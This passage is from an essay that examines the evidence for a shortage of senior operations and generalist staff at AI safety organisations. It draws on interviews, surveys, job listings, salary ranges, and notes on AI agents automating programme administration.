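The two kinds of work are harder to separate in a small organisation, where one person does both. A requirement for knowledge of the field can also cause most of a shortage by itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 people apply to manage a programme. Of these, 20% are competent, 30% are committed to the mission and 10% know the field well. If these traits are unrelated, about two applicants have all three, which is within the range that Kairos reported. If the employer is willing to teach the new hire about the field, 18 applicants qualify. In practice, committed people are more likely to know the field, so the difference would be smaller, but the size of the shortage would still depend heavily on how long the teaching takes.

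### Weeks or years?

In early 2026, two professionals who were trying to move into AI safety asked employers about this. They approached about 20 organisations and got seven interviews and one written answer. One interview was a follow-up, so the eight responses came from at most seven people, mostly at organisations that work on governance or fieldbuilding (attracting, training and connecting people).

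Several of the seven participants thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist jobs in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. One organisation had hired a senior person with no background in the field, who learned enough in weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. The participants disagreed about research managers. One thought a strong project manager would struggle without knowing the research, and another thought seniority mattered more than knowing the research.

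In the comments, someone who had run a small regional AI safety group doubted the claim about weeks. He thought that timescale would require a great deal of individual mentoring, which he doubted anyone provided, and suspected that people who made the claim had low standards. He accepted that an accountant might do well without understanding the field's strategy, but thought an employer who hired someone without that understanding for a broader job would have to limit their chances of promotion, which could be awkward.

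The disagreement is partly about the money and staff time needed to train a newcomer. For a programme manager on $125,000 a year, eight weeks of learning costs about $19,000 in pay, a small expense compared with leaving an important post empty for six months. If the newcomer also needs five hours a week from a senior colleague for a year, that takes more than six weeks of the colleague's working time, and the colleague may be the person the hire was supposed to help. Evidence from employers who have tried both approaches could settle this, but the study has only one clear success, and the commenter offered only an intuition.

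Not all the participants felt short of people. The leader of a small, established research organisation said that finding generalists was not among its main problems, because it had filled its latest operations vacancy through a referral. Someone who matched candidates with employers reported that about half of the roles they filled each year were close to operations, which suggests a lot of hiring but gives little indication of how hard it was.

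All but one of the participants said they found people mainly through personal connections. Several said that open rounds had brought in few applications, whereas Kairos described receiving hundreds. Different employers may have had different experiences. Hiring through referrals also makes a shortage hard to see, because an organisation with good contacts never notices one, and a capable stranger may never hear about the job.

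Employers also differed in what they screened for first. Some looked for commitment to reducing AI risk, while others looked for competence because they thought anyone willing to accept the pay and uncertain prospects was probably committed enough. The same person could therefore count as qualified at one organisation but not at another, so any figure for "qualified applicants" is hard to interpret. Most participants relied on work tests, at least for operations jobs.

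The two interviewers acknowledged that they were inclined to see a gap because they were trying to get through it, and that they had started out hoping to create a fellowship for generalists. They still reported the leader who saw no problem, which counts in their favour. One commenter proposed looking at what organisations spend on different roles instead of asking them what problems they have. Spending would show how much employers were willing to pay for operations staff, though it would not measure a shortage directly.

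### What career changers found

The same two people then interviewed 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and seven people on the employers' side. Thirteen people, with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as law, technology and operations, called the move the most complicated career change they had made. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven said continuing had come to feel unsustainable.

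This implies that many experienced outsiders want these jobs, so a lack of interest cannot explain the empty posts. Whether the outsiders could do the work is less clear. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready for the next stage, but another organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. Both accounts can be true, because it is much easier to look good on paper than to do the job well. Most of the career changers had also come forward after reading the first study, which would have appealed to frustrated people, and the interviewers did not separate those who had found work from those still looking.

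*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Marais, a web designer, had spent six months volunteering, taking courses and attending conferences, which had produced promising leads but no paid contract. A commenter replied that people should stop calling the field "bottlenecked on generalists", since real demand would not require months of unpaid work, and should at least say *highly skilled* generalists. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, asked how an advertisement could say that. He thought "senior" would put off talented young people and "highly skilled" would mostly test applicants' confidence. He said that asking trusted contacts for names worked, but it meant he didn't hire from outside his own circle.

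Employers may also be searching too narrowly. In August, 80,000 Hours (2026) advertised for someone to improve the database it uses to find candidates for employers, and said that roughly half the people hired in its searches had never been in that database. The figure covers all kinds of role, not only operations, but it suggests that many suitable people are unknown even to the field's best-known careers adviser.

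BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that organisations would accept an excellent record on similar projects outside AI safety, because few candidates had five years' experience in the field. They still wanted people who could explain in their own words why the work mattered.

### Are senior researchers scarcer?

MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers, concluded instead that a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones was limiting the field. It had interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, think tanks, nonprofits, safety businesses and government bodies in the last quarter of 2025. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so organisations with money to grow still turned down promising juniors and hired only people who could work alone.

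The choice of interviewees probably explains part of the difference. MATS concentrated on technical AI safety and spoke to fewer people in governance, and many of its interviewees led teams or programmes. People tend to notice shortages in their own work, so a research lead may report too few supervisors for junior researchers, and an operations director too few people to organise conferences. One person conducted and analysed all 23 interviews, and MATS described the result as a synthesis of impressions. Neither MATS nor Kairos published a ranking in which the same people compared a senior researcher with a senior generalist.

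The two accounts also overlap, because an organisation can lack supervisors and still need someone to run its hiring. MATS reported growing demand for "Amplifiers", who support research, manage projects across organisations and turn technical work into action. Most would count as generalists, and MATS was hiring such people itself. Its *Recruiting Lead* set out plans to fill more than 40 posts in a year and double the team, and MATS was looking for its first dedicated recruiter, a head of personnel and a chief operating officer.

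### How much published evidence is there?

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) is an attempt to collect everything written about the field's hiring needs in the three years to late April 2026, by someone who had been in the field for about four months. It concludes that operations jobs seem to be among the hardest to fill, especially senior posts such as head of operations and chief of staff. Employers want people who are both experienced and committed to the mission, but mostly find people who are only one or the other.

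The evidence for this conclusion is thin. For operations, it consists largely of recent forum posts, anecdotes, unpublished data and five unpublished interviews with senior operations professionals. In other areas, such as governance, the most detailed public source dated from 2023. The author warned that the review relied heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot, especially MATS. The author also found no solid evidence that the field had too few founders.

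Several of the sources from the spring of 2026 are also not fully independent of one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The review repeats the estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows that Kairos had used, and a senior figure at MATS and both people behind the eight-response study commented on its draft.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* states that there are "close to no pools" of experienced fieldbuilders outside the community. In the comments, a reader pointed to the environmental, labour and religious movements, which have employed organisers for decades. The author replied that such people exist but are hard to find, since no group brings them together and their job titles rarely mention fieldbuilding. This is weaker than the original claim, and it describes a problem that a good recruiter could reduce.

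Job listings give a more neutral view of demand. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers three years of AI safety listings on 80,000 Hours' job board. For leadership jobs, employers most often wanted management skills combined with operations, strategy or policy skills, and placed little weight on research skills. This supports the idea that organisations need senior operations people, but listings do not show how many good candidates applied.

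### Vacancies and pay in 2026

Organisations were hiring in 2026. In May, Koehler (2026) wrote in *80,000 Hours is hiring a lot right now* that staff capacity was one of the charity's biggest bottlenecks. The charity had just grown to 50 staff and was advertising eight posts, some in operations. In the second half of the year, Kairos (2026) announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving and ten open roles, and said it was setting up a proper operations team. It had grown from three staff in January to 12, so it had recruited several people during the shortage it described.

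GovAI, which researches AI governance, had three core staff at the end of 2021 and now has more than 45, of whom 13 work in operations, according to its job advertisement *Director of Operations*. The director would lead the operations team, but GovAI did not require previous exposure to AI governance or experience in a similar role. This does not fit well with the view that every senior operations post demands deep knowledge of the field.

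Forethought's *Operations Associate / Manager* (2026), by contrast, was open to excellent new graduates. Forethought, an Oxford research group with 15 staff, wanted a second operations person to handle finance, personnel, the office, IT and retreats. The Safe AI Forum (2025), a team of nine, had advertised a similar post the previous December.

| Employer | Role | Advertised pay |
|---|---|---|
| Safe AI Forum | Operations associate | $68,750 to $96,082 in the US |
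| Safe AI Forum | Operations specialist | $85,938 to $120,102 in the US |
| Forethought | Operations associate or manager | £75,000 to £100,000 in Oxford; $118,000 to $150,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| Kairos | Generalist | $105,000 to $145,000; up to $200,000 in the Bay Area |
| Kairos | Programme manager or head of a programme or team | $140,000 to $195,000; up to $270,000 in the Bay Area |
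| GovAI | Director of operations | $155,000 to $190,000 in Washington |

Forethought's Bay Area salary range is roughly double what the most competitive effective altruist organisations in expensive cities paid beginners in 2019, a much bigger rise than general inflation explains. Either a shortage or generous donors could be the reason. The employers are also different, and Forethought's range includes people with a few years' experience.

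Comparing pay between roles is more informative. Kairos offered its senior staff only about a third more than its generalists, which is modest if experienced people are the scarce ones. The spring review also noted that technical jobs usually pay better than generalist ones, but no source shows whether the gap is closing. AI companies also compete for researchers and push up their pay, so the gap may be weak evidence of which group AI safety organisations need more.

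Employers also signal urgency through referral bonuses and flexibility on pay. Forethought offered £3,000 to anyone who referred the person it hired, provided it did not already know that person. That is about a fifth of the $20,000 bonus that marked the most desperate need in the January 2022 ratings. GovAI was willing to exceed its salary range if pay would otherwise stop a candidate from accepting. Both employers seem willing to pay something for better candidates, but not desperate for them.

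The shortage of entry-level openings is easier to see. On 17 June 2026, the *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open roles of all kinds at eight AI safety organisations. About 46% had explicitly senior titles, and only 6%, or about four jobs, were clearly open to people early in their careers. A count on a single day exaggerates the share of jobs that take a long time to fill. If employers post equal numbers of senior and junior jobs, but the senior ones stay open twice as long, two-thirds of the jobs open on any day will be senior. So the figures could mean that employers want mostly senior people, that senior people are harder to find, or both.

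Reports of what happened after a hire would be better evidence of a real constraint, but they are rare. One of the few, Coefficient Giving's *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*, describes leadership capacity as a growing constraint on a team that expected to recommend more than $500 million of grants in 2025. It says that hiring chiefs of staff and similar people had helped, but it is a recruitment notice and doesn't measure how much they helped.

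### AI agents and the amount of work

AI agents can now do some operations work, which could reduce the need for staff. *Claudifying program operations at HIP* describes how High Impact Professionals, a charity that helps experienced professionals find high-impact jobs, uses an AI agent called Claude Code to administer its main programme. Staff had listed about 350 tasks for each round of the programme and had mostly automated 11% of them. For example, when a participant drops out, the agent updates about 15 internal systems. Staff had never managed to update them all by hand.

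The charity High Impact Professionals estimated that the agent produced about as much as an extra team member, for a subscription of $40 per person per month for most of the team. People still check the results before anything goes out. The charity was not counting the minutes staff spent on each round, including checking and repairs, and a commenter suggested that it do so. Its rounds had also grown from 30 participants in 2024 to more than 100, and it wanted automation mainly to support more people.

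AI has also created operations work. Employers in the eight-response study complained that AI had made applying so easy that a large number of applications no longer showed real interest. Annual applications for GovAI's seasonal fellowship rose from roughly 500 to more than 15,000 in three years. Applications to SPAR, a research programme run by Kairos, rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. Growing public concern about AI explains some of the increase, but someone still has to sort the applications. Kairos was automating much of its screening, and GovAI advertised for a *Hiring Specialist* to run hiring rounds from start to finish.

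AI could increase or reduce the need for operations staff. Forethought wanted its new recruit to automate work with AI, but it also thought it might one day spend far more on computing for automated research and need much more infrastructure to support it. If AI agents mainly take over routine tasks, employers may need fewer beginners and still lack people with judgement. MATS found that organisations expected something like this for technical staff within two to five years. Beginners would then have fewer chances to gain the experience that employers say is missing.

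### Better evidence than in 2018?

Recent surveys have asked better questions than the leaders surveys, which asked what skills organisations would need. Two surveys cited by 80,000 Hours identified the jobs that AI safety organisations found hardest to fill, and senior management and operations came top in both. One of the two is probably the survey reported in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes 2025), which had responses from 38 people running organisations in the field. About as many people answered the 2018 survey, but most of them did not work on AI. The newer research also includes people who had tried to get into the field, whom the 2018 interviews left out.

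The evidence has become harder to check in one respect. 80,000 Hours named its 2018 interviewees, so readers could see what they stood to gain. Kairos kept its employers anonymous because it had not asked permission to disclose their hiring results, and the eight-response study did not name its participants either, so two accounts of a failed search could describe the same vacancy. Many of the people describing the shortage still run programmes to relieve it or want jobs in the field.

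The evidence makes it fairly likely that AI safety organisations are short of experienced people who can run teams and also understand the field. It gives little reason to think that they lack accountants, or beginners who want to work in operations. It is still unknown how many senior posts stay empty, or for how long.

Kairos is building Talent Commons, a database in which organisations share information, with consent, about their applicants. If employers also used it to record failed hiring searches and where rejected finalists went next, it could supply much of the evidence that has been missing since 2018.
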